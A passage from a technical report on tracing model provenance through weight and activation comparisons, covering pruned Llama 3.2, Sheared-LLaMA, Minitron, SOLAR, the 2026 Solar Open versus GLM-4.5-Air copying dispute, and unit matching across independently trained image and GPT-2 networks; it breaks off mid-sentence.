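Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model are missing from the smaller one. They are six apart, so Meta seems to have removed blocks at regular intervals.

The estimate of 0.09 assumes that the two-matching test's p-values are accurate near 10^−4. The 141 independent Llama-style pairs are too few to confirm this, because they provide only 4,512 comparisons between blocks at the same depth, and fewer than one of those should have a p-value below 10^−4 by chance.

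The results for the 3B model are more reassuring. All 868 pairs of non-corresponding blocks stayed above the threshold. The 28 matches are also in the right order, although the test doesn't use depth. If the 3B model's 28 blocks had been paired at random with 28 different blocks of the larger model, the chance of their being in increasing order would be 1/28!, or about 3 × 10^−30.

The matches are what one would expect from the pruning that Meta describes, and distillation alone is unlikely to explain them. A new layer trained to imitate an old layer's outputs can pass the two-matching test, as the retrained Vicuna layers did, but Meta's distillation targets were the larger models' final predictions, not the outputs of individual layers.

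### Which hidden units Meta kept

Matching the hidden units of two paired blocks shows which units pruning kept. Zhu and colleagues matched the up values in the first block of the 3B model with those in the first block of the 8B model, which paired each of the 3B model's 8,192 units with one of the 8B model's 14,336. The partners were spread over the whole layer, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192 units.

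Even spacing means that pruning kept about four of every seven original units. If the kept units also stayed in order, unit 4,000 of the small layer would come from near unit 7,000 of the original. The rank version of the test would then easily detect the relation, but a search for units with unchanged indices would find very few.

Some evidence suggests that Meta preserved the order of the residual channels. Zhang and Goldstein applied MDIR to the word vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The large entries of the resulting matrix formed an irregular slanted curve with a slope of about 1/2. Such a curve would appear if Meta kept half of the 4,096 channels, scattered over the full range but in their original order. The p-value bound was 10^−6,918.

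### The three untraced blocks of the 1B model

The two-matching test traced 13 of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 blocks to blocks in Llama 3.1. Blocks 1 to 6 came from the blocks with the same numbers, blocks 7 to 11 from blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and blocks 15 and 16 from blocks 31 and 32. Blocks 12, 13 and 14 had no match below the threshold.

From block 6 to block 21, Meta kept every third block, which suggests that the three untraced blocks came from blocks 24, 27 and 30. Zhang and Goldstein found the same three by comparing the models' attention layers (they number blocks from 0, so they list 23, 26 and 29), and their map agrees with all 13 of the other matches. There are 84 ways to choose three blocks, in order, from those between 21 and 31, and only this one continues the regular spacing.

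MDIR's layer map uses the attention value matrices, which contain no hidden units, so it shows only where the attention parts of blocks 12 to 14 came from. Meta could have replaced the MLP layers, but it seems much more likely that the hidden units came from the same blocks as the attention parts and changed too much for the test to match them. The 1B model lost half its blocks and half its residual channels, so the later training had a lot to repair.

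The test can also miss a substantial relation at this threshold. With 8,192 units, a p-value of 10^−4 requires an r of about 0.04. By this report's own calculation, if the gate and up matchings agreed on the partners of 300 units and the rest were scattered at random, the test would still miss the relation more often than not. Two unrelated random matchings would agree on about 0.6 units on average (8,192/14,336), so counting agreements would be a much more sensitive way to examine the three blocks.

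### Sheared-LLaMA and Minitron

Zhu and colleagues repeated the search on three more pruned models. The two Sheared-LLaMA models were pruned from Llama 2 7B, and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base was pruned from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pruned model | Blocks traced | Blocks of the source model | Threshold | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 of 28 | all except 11, 17, 23, 29 | 10^−4 | 0.09 |
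| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 | 10^−4 | 0.05 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 32 of 32 | 1–32 | 10^−90 | none |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 | 10^−5 | 0.008 |
| Minitron 4B Depth | 16 of 16 | 1–15, 32 | 10^−90 | none |

Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the thresholds differ between models, but the expected number of false matches is small in every case.

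Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B is narrower than its source but has the same depth. Each block has 6,912 hidden units instead of 11,008, and 2,560 residual channels instead of 4,096. All 32 blocks still matched their originals at the very strict threshold, so removing more than a third of the units and channels does not by itself prevent a block from being matched to its source.

Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B has 24 blocks, each with 5,504 hidden units, half as many as in the Llama 2 model it was pruned from. Its source blocks are irregularly spaced, unlike those of the Llama 3.2 models, which suggests that its developers did not simply pick blocks at regular intervals. Its one untraced block, block 11, lies between blocks that came from Llama 2 blocks 12 and 16. If pruning kept the blocks in order, block 11 must come from Llama 2 block 13, 14 or 15.

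Minitron had the most drastic cut in depth. NVIDIA, the chip company that made it, kept the first 15 blocks and the last one, and removed the 16 in between. NVIDIA generally recommends reducing a model's width rather than its depth, at least for models of up to about 15 billion weights. Depth pruning is easier to trace, though, because the surviving blocks keep all their hidden units in the original order. Once investigators know that block 16 comes from block 32, they can use the identity map again and apply the ordinary weight-row test.

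### StripedHyena and Mistral

Models can also share only some of their matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines attention with a different type of layer, and some of its layers come from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' word vectors and the matrices of their first blocks one at a time, using the rank correlation with the identity map.

| Matrix | What one row represents | p-value |
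|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | a token | 1.6 × 10^−16 |
| Attention query | a coordinate within an attention head | 6.2 × 10^−190 |
| Attention key | a coordinate within an attention head | 1.5 × 10^−7 |
| Attention value | a coordinate within an attention head | 1.6 × 10^−114 |
| Attention output | a residual channel | 0.010 |
| MLP gate (G) | a hidden unit | 0.517 |
| MLP up (U) | a hidden unit | 0.716 |
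| MLP down (D) | a residual channel | 6.0 × 10^−80 |

The gate and up rows show no evidence of a relation, but the down-projection D in the same MLP layer has a tiny p-value. This can happen because each hidden unit is a column of D, not a row. Row 5 of D holds the weights from all the hidden units to residual channel 5. If row 5 of one model's D matches row 5 of the other's, channel 5 has kept its position, even if the hidden units were renumbered.

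That only partly explains why D matches. The rows of the attention output matrix are also residual channels, but its p-value is 0.010, which is weak evidence when testing eight matrices. Each row of D also has one entry per hidden unit, in order, so the cosine between corresponding rows should be close to zero if the two models' units are unrelated. Perhaps StripedHyena's developers started from Mistral's D but not from its G and U. Or the rows may share something that doesn't depend on the order of the units, such as a nonzero mean characteristic of each channel.

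The size of the correlation is consistent with both explanations. With 4,096 channels, a p-value of 6 × 10^−80 corresponds to an r of about 0.29, well below the value near 1 that a lightly fine-tuned copy would give.

The word-vector result also needs caution. Zhu and colleagues read it as a sign that the two models probably share a table of word vectors, but if the rows are tokens, the theorem about reordering does not cover them. Training doesn't treat tokens alike, since some are far more common than others, and tokenizers often give common word-pieces lower numbers. A matching that only paired common tokens with common tokens could therefore produce a small positive correlation between independent models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an r of only about 0.05 is enough to give the reported p-value. The query and value matrices are much stronger evidence that StripedHyena inherited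 weights from Mistral.

### SOLAR-10.7B as a check by another method

The developers of SOLAR-10.7B did the opposite of pruning and built a deeper model by repeating blocks of a smaller one. They documented how they did it, so a block map of the model can be checked against a known answer. Zhang and Goldstein used MDIR to compare the attention value matrices of every SOLAR block with those of Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks. They found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 blocks followed by its last 24, which matches the developers' technical report.

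| Blocks of SOLAR-10.7B | Matching blocks of Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | 1–24 |
| 25–48 | 9–32 |

Mistral's blocks 9 to 24 appear twice in SOLAR. A search that allowed each source block only one descendant would miss 16 of SOLAR's 48 blocks, so testing every pair separately is safer than looking for a one-to-one matching. REEF, which compares activations, gave only a blurred pattern for the same two models. When Zhang and Goldstein compared the unrelated models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B block by block, MDIR's map showed only noise.

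## The dispute over Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

A public dispute in South Korea in January 2026 centered on a similarity score that almost any two language models would have reached. Upstage, a Seoul startup, had unveiled Solar Open 100B on 30 December as its entry in a government project to build Korean foundation models. According to KoreaTechDesk, teams had to train their models from scratch, which the science ministry judges by evidence such as random starting weights and a traceable training record. Five teams were competing, and one would drop out after the first evaluation that month.

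On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, wrote online that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes him as calling it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project. His main evidence was the high cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. Both models use the RMSNorm variant, so these weights are the learned gains described earlier, one for each of the 4,096 residual channels.

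Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the score as 96.8% "in certain sections", while Sionic AI's later correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original figure as 0.99. The correction also reports that the cosine similarity ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the layer, so both figures could be right for different layers.

DigitalToday reports that Upstage responded on 2 January with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, and that some 2,000 more watched live. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). He called the LayerNorm result a statistical illusion and compared it to opening two English dictionaries and saying their contents are alike. He also said that the LayerNorm weights in question make up about 0.0004% of the model,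 which is correct, since two lists of 4,096 gains in each of 48 blocks come to 393,216 of its 102.6 billion weights. But Kim added that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different, which does not follow, because Ko's LayerNorm comparison did not cover those weights.

Ko apologised the next day for going public "without more rigorously verifying the basis", in the words DigitalToday quotes.

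### Why unrelated gains have a high cosine

RMSNorm gains usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training, so they have the kind of common offset that inflates a cosine. Take these two lists of four gains:

a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1).

Knowing whether a channel is high or low in a doesn't help predict whether it is high or low in b. But the dot product of a and b is 4.00 and each list has a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine is 0.99. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every entry leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose dot product is 0. The cosine after this subtraction is the Pearson correlation, r.

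A general formula connects the two measures. If c_a and c_b are the standard deviations of the two lists divided by their means, then

cos(a, b) = (1 + r c_a c_b) / √((1 + c_a²)(1 + c_b²)).

When both ratios are 0.23, unrelated lists have a cosine of 0.95, and the cosine ranges only from 0.90 for perfect disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A reader who assumes that unrelated models score 0 will badly misjudge the result.

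### Comparison with other pairs of models

In its correction, Sionic AI recalculated the similarity with Pearson correlations and added two models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 was fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent model from Microsoft with the same number of residual channels.

| Pair | Related? | Raw cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
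| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | no | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | no | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Phi rows alone would have been enough to undermine the original claim, because Phi, a Microsoft model that nobody had accused of copying, scores at least as high against GLM as Solar does.

The INTELLECT-3 row could be misleading if its developers had frozen the gains during fine-tuning, since identical gains would then be expected. Sionic AI checked and found that fine-tuning had changed about 96% of the values in the earliest layers and about 0.1% in deep ones. The changes were very small, averaging around 0.0005 in the first layer. Solar's gains differ from GLM's by much more, averaging 0.3 to 0.4 where GLM's average about 1.

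In case the layers had shifted, Sionic AI also compared each of 47 layers in one model with each of 47 in the other. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers with the same number and 0.011 for the rest. Some of the detailed figures are inconsistent. The reported standard deviation for the same-layer cosines is 0.0012 around an average of 0.9497, but one layer at 0.99 would by itself raise it to about 0.006. An error of that size would hardly affect the contrast between 0.01 and 1.00.

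Centring is not always needed to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. On 27 pairs of GPT-2-style models, the signatures in *Training Leaves Traces* separated the two groups perfectly with or without centring. If Ko had included INTELLECT-3, his raw cosine would also have put it closest to GLM.

### Calibrating the gains by shuffling

Random reordering, which Zhu and colleagues use in PERMTEST, would have exposed the mistake without any other models. An investigator shuffles the channels of one model, using the same shuffle in every layer, and recalculates the score. Shuffling changes neither the mean nor the length of a list, so by the formula above the raw cosine changes only when r does. With 4,096 channels, r has a standard deviation of about 0.016 under shuffling. If the raw cosine were centred on 0.95, it would stay within about 0.0015 of that in 95% of shuffles, and the score that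 looked incriminating would fall in the middle of the shuffled scores.

For a single layer, PERMTEST therefore gives the same p-value for the raw cosine as for the Pearson correlation. For r = 0.013, the p-value is about 0.2.

The 47 layers are not independent, because they all use the same residual channels. A channel with large gains throughout Solar might happen to have large gains throughout GLM, and that one coincidence would then appear 47 times. Treating the layers as independent would put their average of 0.013 more than five standard errors from zero and overstate the evidence for a relation. The same shuffle has to apply to every layer to preserve the dependence between them. The similar average for mismatched layers also suggests that whatever produces it does not depend on depth.

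A correlation near zero can't rule out copying either, because a careful copyist could have replaced all the gains, as Zhu and colleagues did in their disguise.

### Which rows could have been matched

The two models have similar designs, but many of their matrices have different shapes. The figures below come from *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *GLM-4.5* (2025), except for GLM's vocabulary size, which is the approximate number Kim gave.

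| | Solar Open 100B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 48 | 46 |
| Residual channels | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Experts per block | 128 + 1 shared | 128 + 1 shared, except in one block |
| Hidden units per expert | 1,280 | 1,408 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Vocabulary | 196,608 | about 150,000 |

Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air are both mixture-of-experts models. A block contains many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router picks eight experts for each token. *Solar Open Technical Report* describes this configuration as close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

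Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's shape, so Solar could not be a fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air in the sense that INTELLECT-3 is. Someone would have had to remove attention heads and hidden units, add two blocks and then retrain. Such changes are possible, and Upstage itself had built SOLAR-10.7B out of repeated Mistral blocks. The accusation therefore resembles the case of the pruned Llama models, and a test would have to look for parts of GLM-4.5-Air that survive in Solar.

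A good first test would apply MDIR to the word vectors. Kim said that the two vocabularies share about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's, and MDIR could use all of them to find a rotation between the models' channels. Under Zhang and Goldstein's bound, the matched entries would have to sum to about 245 out of a possible 4,096 for the result to be significant. The much lower threshold for the diagonal would apply if the investigator assumed in advance that nobody had reordered the channels. Either test would be far more informative than Ko's follow-up claim that the two models' word vectors have virtually the same distribution. Matching distributions are no evidence of copying, because shuffling every number in a table leaves its distribution unchanged.

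The attention value matrices also have the same shape in both models, with 1,024 rows of 4,096 weights per block. The chance distribution differs slightly from the one for hidden units because the shuffles can only reorder coordinates within a head or reorder whole heads. Training treats the coordinates within a head alike, and whole heads alike, but moving a coordinate from one head to another changes what the model computes.

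Experts add a further layer of arbitrary numbering. Reordering a block's 128 routed experts, along with the router's rows, leaves the output unchanged, and so does reordering the units inside each expert. An investigator therefore has to match experts first and units second. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) shows how to score two experts without knowing the order of their units. If A is an expert's matrix of weight rows, the score uses AᵀA. Reordering the units turns A into PA, where P is a permutation matrix, and since PᵀP is the identity matrix,

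(PA)ᵀ(PA) = AᵀPᵀPA = AᵀA.

This product always has 4,096 rows and columns, so experts with 1,280 and 1,408 units are still comparable.

If the two models were trained independently and their training treated the experts alike, the probability that ten or more of the 128 experts match the expert with the same index is at most 1/10!, or about 3 in 10 million. If one model were a copy that kept the experts in order, nearly all 128 would match by index. Matched experts differ in width, so there is no identity map between their hidden units, and comparing those units would require either the rank version of the test for pruned layers or the two-matching test.

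The absolute scores would again need a baseline. If the score is the cosine between the two AᵀA tables, two unrelated experts of these sizes with random weights would score about 0.25, according to a calculation made for this report. That offset is roughly the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which experts the assignment algorithm matches.

### The same fault in CKA

Sionic AI recommends HuRef and REEF as the next step. REEF relies on CKA, which also gives high scores to unrelated models. CKA is in effect the cosine between two tables of dot products, and the diagonal of each table holds each input's dot product with itself. Those entries are always positive, so they raise the score much as the shared mean does when gains are compared.

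The size of the effect is easy to work out for random activations. Suppose there are n inputs and d independent channels, each with variance 1. Every diagonal entry is then close to d, while the others scatter around zero with a variance of d. The dot product of two unrelated tables is about nd², and the squared length of each is about nd² + n²d. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d / (d + n).

With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, the score comes to 0.976, which matches the simulation in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. Debiasing, which sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the remaining error, lowers the score to 0.001.

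Real activations are less random than this, and a few directions often account for most of the variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore ties the baseline to the effective number of dimensions, not to the width of the layer. The problem also affects neuroscience, where recordings are few and have many dimensions. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) shuffled real brain data so that the responses no longer matched their stimuli, and ordinary CKA barely changed. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) corrects a separate bias that arises when researchers can record only some of the neurons. This bias matters less for open language models, since software can read every channel.

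Choosing the best-scoring layer also inflates a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both this and network width distorted earlier evidence that large models converge on a common representation. After correcting for both, it finds little evidence of global convergence, although models still tend to agree on which inputs are close neighbours. The 0.99 for Solar and GLM was likewise the highest value among 47 layers.

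Debiasing doesn't make CKA a reliable test of origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applied the debiased version to seven unrelated pretrained models, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. REEF takes scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. Pairs of the same seven architectures averaged 0.46 with random weights and 0.69 with trained weights, which suggests that training made the models more alike. In a larger comparison, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own chat version (0.674). A high REEF score between Solar and GLM would therefore have been likely even if Upstage had copied nothing.

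Subtracting an estimated baseline may not bring unrelated models' scores to zero either. *TokenPrint* (2026), a token-based fingerprint, subtracts the score that two models get on mismatched inputs, yet unrelated models still average 0.166. It therefore also shuffles the family labels to test whether models from the same family score higher than others, which gives a p-value below 0.0001.

### Training records

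Ko's withdrawal removed the evidence for copying, but the gains could not prove that Upstage had started from random weights. The training records are more direct evidence. According to KoreaTechDesk, the loss curves that Kim showed started high and fell gradually. A model built on GLM's weights would normally start with a much lower loss, or its loss would fall quickly if someone had cut parts out. *Solar Open Technical Report* shows that Solar needed about 11 trillion tokens to match GLM's base model on English benchmarks.

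The reported amount of computing is also plausible. Upstage reports training on 19.7 trillion tokens with 480 GPUs, at speeds that rose from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second, evidently per GPU. The full run would take 119 days at the lower speed and 66 at the higher one, so the three months Upstage had planned is consistent with these figures.

Training a model from scratch can still involve other models. Upstage used answers from GLM-4.5-Air and other models to train a classifier that rates question difficulty, then used the classifier to select training data. Solar and GLM are still independent by Zhu and colleagues' definition, because none of GLM's weights went into Solar. Ko also complained that Upstage had reused GLM's code without credit, which a comparison of weights can't test. Kim replied that Zhipu's training code isn't public. He said that Upstage had used parts of an open-source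 codebase for running the model, as its licence allows, and had since corrected the attribution.

Saved checkpoints are better evidence than logs, which are easy to edit. An outside investigator could take a series of checkpoints that begins at the random starting weights and match the hidden units of each checkpoint to those of the next. In a genuine run, almost every unit should keep its index all the way to the published model. If Upstage had switched to GLM's weights partway through, the units before and after the switch would no longer match.

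## Image networks trained from different random starts

The positions of matched units carry no information when two networks are trained independently, as the OLMo pair showed, but their similarity can still show whether the two training runs produced the same units. Researchers have studied this question mostly in image networks, which require little enough compute that they can be trained several times.

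### Four networks trained on the same photographs

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from different random starts. The design closely followed AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, with five convolutional layers and then three ordinary ones. A unit in a convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its activation row lists its values at all positions in all images. The four networks were almost equally accurate, naming the right category for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images.

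Li and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the activation rows of every pair of units in the same layer, one from each network. They then paired the units by optimal one-to-one matching and by semi-matching, which pairs each unit of the first network with its most similar unit in the second and allows repeats. The average correlation under semi-matching is always at least as high as under one-to-one matching, and the difference shows how much the one-to-one rule lowers it.

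In the first layer, both methods chose the same partner for most units, especially the best-matched ones. Correlations under semi-matching ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some units recurred almost exactly while others had no close counterpart. Agreement was much weaker in the middle of the network.

| Layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
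| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.162 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.337 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.383 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.423 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.436 |

In conv4, only about 31 of the 384 units had a match with a correlation above 0.5, even though each had four times as many candidates as a unit in conv1. The choice of correlation seems to matter little, since seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same when Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

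The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, which tested whether a unit with no one-to-one match in the other network might correspond to a combination of several units there. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv1, a map that used an average of 4.7 units per prediction had an error of 0.235, and in conv2, a map that used an average of 2.5 had an error of 0.392.

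These errors are larger than they look, because a map that predicts nothing probably scores about 0.5. With the heaviest penalty, which should leave almost no weights, the error was between 0.48 and 0.52 in every layer. On that scale, the sparse maps left about 47% of the variation unexplained in conv1 and 78% in conv2. The maps for the deeper layers were worse, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. Problems with the fitting may be part of the reason. A map without a penalty can reproduce any penalised map, yet in all five layers one of the penalised maps had a lower error, which suggests that training stopped too early or that the maps overfitted. The deeper layers may therefore agree more than the table indicates.

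### A stricter criterion

Three years later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, finding that "almost no single neuron (or a small set of neurons)" learned similar representations in two networks. They trained VGG and ResNet models, two families of deeper image networks, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each experiment they compared five networks trained from different random starts.

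They compared groups of units instead of individual pairs. The span of a group is the set of all activation rows that weighted sums of its units can produce. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other match if, for every unit in X, the distance from its activation row z to the span of Y is at most a tolerance ε times the length of z, and the same holds for every unit in Y with respect to the span of X. They used spans because the next layer receives only weighted sums of the units, so two groups with the same span can supply it with the same information.

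To find the largest match, Wang and colleagues start with all the units of both layers. They delete every unit whose row is too far from the span of the other network's remaining units, and repeat until there are none left to delete. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units that survive. This share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and, in networks with good accuracy, near the output. Wang and colleagues argue that layers near the output agree because two accurate networks must give similar answers. They also looked for matches that do not break down into smaller ones, and found very few small matches of this kind, even in layers that agreed overall.

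The criterion explains much of the difference from the earlier study. For a match between two single units, the distance from one row to the line through the other is the row's length times the sine of the angle between them. The pair therefore counts only if

|cos(x, y)| ≥ √(1 − ε²).

The cosine must be at least 0.87 when ε = 0.5 and at least 0.95 when ε = 0.3. A pair at Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would count only if ε were at least 0.87. The same conversion works for their linear maps if we ignore the subtraction of means. The best map for conv4 left about 85% of the variation unexplained, which corresponds to an ε of 0.92, so the strict criterion would reject most of that layer too.

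The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, since many units can have a partner that behaves somewhat like them even if few beyond the first layers have one that could replace them. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their networks really learned different representations or whether matching subspaces is a poor way to measure similarity.

### Split features, rotated groups and unequal widths

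One-to-one matching can also give a low similarity for layers that contain the same information. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters to represent human faces and another that uses five. Five of the six filters can be matched reasonably well, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit. They suggest this is one reason one-to-one matching often does much worse than semi-matching on the units where the two methods differ.

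Rotation causes a similar problem. Suppose two units in network A have uncorrelated activation rows p and q of equal length, and two units in network B have the rows (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Each row is an exact linear combination of the other network's two rows, so the two pairs match perfectly under the criterion of Wang and colleagues. But no unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B.

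Semi-matching still works on layers of unequal width, but it favours wide layers, because a unit with more candidates is more likely to find a good match. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with two networks, X and Y, that have three units each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, that contains all six units. Semi-matching gives a perfect score from X to Z and from Y to Z, although X and Y score 0 with each other. A rectangular assignment solver, which leaves some of Z's units unmatched, gives the same misleading result. Using such a solver did no harm for the pruned Llama models, where the aim was to find out which units had survived, not to score the similarity of whole layers.

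To correct this, Khosla and Williams allow a unit to divide itself among several partners. Their soft matching score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σ P_ij (x_i · y_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of units. The rows x_i and y_j have a mean of 0 and a length of 1, so each dot product is a correlation. P is a table of non-negative weights with one row for each of the N_x units in X and one column for each of the N_y units in Y. Every row of P adds up to 1/N_x and every column to 1/N_y. Khosla and Williams compare P to a plan for shipping goods from one set of warehouses to another, where every sender has to ship its whole stock and every receiver has to take exactly its quota.

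In the example, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but each unit of Z can be assigned only 1/6. Half of the weight of each unit of X therefore goes to its copy in Z, and the other half goes to units uncorrelated with it. The total is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, a reasonable score for a layer that makes up half of another. Unlike the semi-matching score, this score is the same in both directions. The related soft matching distance, which uses squared distances instead of correlations, also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

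If the two layers have equal width, the best P is a one-to-one matching, and the soft score equals the matched similarity. Soft matching therefore handles unequal widths but not rotated groups, and it helps with split features only as far as the widths allow.

### The chance baseline for matched similarity

Unrelated units can look similar after matching, because the matching picks each partner from many candidates. A matched similarity of 0.3 or 0.5 therefore may not indicate partial agreement. Suppose two unrelated layers each have 384 units, and each unit has one recorded value for each of 100 images. Each correlation then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a unit's highest correlation is typically about 0.3. With 10,000 images, that maximum falls to about 0.03. Li and colleagues used the whole ImageNet validation set, so too few images cannot explain their results.

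Units can also correlate by chance because a layer's activations often vary mainly along a few directions, for example when many units respond to contrast. More data does not remove this similarity. Suppose two networks represent the same 30 directions equally strongly, but each unit responds to a random combination of them. By a rough calculation for this report, a unit's best match among 384 candidates would still have a correlation of about 0.5. That is the threshold in the table above, so some of those matches may reflect a shared low-dimensional space rather than shared units. Wang and colleagues similarly note that high similarity is easier to reach in layers near the input, because filters there have few weights, which limits the space of their outputs.

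An investigator can estimate both effects from the data. Shuffling the order of the images for one network destroys every relation between the two networks' activations, so it gives the matched similarity of unrelated networks. Randomly rotating one network's activations preserves the information in the layer but destroys the individual units, so it gives the matched similarity of networks that represent the same information in unrelated units. A score well above the shuffled baseline but equal to the rotated one would mean that the networks share information but not units.

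Khosla and Williams ran the rotation test on small image networks. They gradually rotated one network's activations, from no rotation to a completely random one, and recalculated the soft matching score at each step. Between two ResNet20 networks with different random starts, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. The score also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The original units of separately trained networks therefore match better than random mixtures of them would. Measures such as CKA don't show this, because rotation doesn't change their scores.

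The result is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues, since units can be more alike than chance predicts and still be too different to pass a strict threshold. Khosla and Williams suggest that the similarity between units may come from ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, which image networks usually apply to each unit separately. This treats the units' own axes differently from rotated ones, so training may favour particular axes.

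### When features share units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may also represent more features than it has units by having each unit help represent several features that rarely occur together, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Two networks could then learn the same features but distribute them differently over their units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this lowers the matched similarity.

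Let Z be a table of feature values with one row per input and one column per feature, and let the features be uncorrelated with equal variance. The activations of the two networks are ZA and ZB, where each column of A or B lists how much of every feature goes into one unit. If these columns have length 1, the correlation between a unit of the first network and a unit of the second is the dot product of their columns. The matching therefore compares how the units mix features, and two networks get a perfect score only if A and B have the same columns, in any order.

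Suppose each unit in the first network represents one feature and a unit in the second mixes three features equally. That unit's column has three entries of 1/√3, so its correlation with any of the three single-feature units is 1/√3 (about 0.58). With n features per unit, the correlation is 1/√n. At n = 5 it is 0.45, so every unit would fall below the threshold of 0.5 even though both networks represent the same features perfectly. The score can also drop when both networks mix the same number of features. If one network pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best-matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

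To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starts. Each network compressed 64 known features, each active in about 10% of the inputs, into 8, 16 or 32 units. Across the features that both networks had learned, almost every unit's mix of features had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features and matched those instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, and came close to 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all the features. It fell with 8 units, probably because the two networks had learned few of the same features.

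Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet models trained from different random starts, using pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of vision transformers. Separating the features raised the score in the deep layer of both architectures and in the intermediate layer of the transformer, but lowered it in the intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that this layer contains simpler features that are only slightly mixed, so the autoencoders' errors outweigh the benefit of separating them.

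The toy results are convincing because the true features are known. For the ImageNet models, Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might have constructed new representations instead of recovering existing features. In a second test, they used linear regression to predict one network from the other. Separating the features of the first network generally improved the predictions, but separating the features of both almost always made them worse. Because of superposition, a low matched similarity does not prove that two networks learned different things, but it is not yet clear how much of the disagreement in large image networks superposition accounts for.

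### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Individual units agree less across language models than they do across the first layers of image networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the GPT-2 architecture but different random seeds. They recorded every hidden unit's values on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one model, they then found its highest correlation with any unit, in any layer, of each of the other four models. This is semi-matching, so several units can share a partner.

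They built a chance baseline into the measure. For each layer of the other model, they mixed the units with a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and found the highest correlation with these mixtures. The excess correlation of unit i is the difference, averaged over the other models m:

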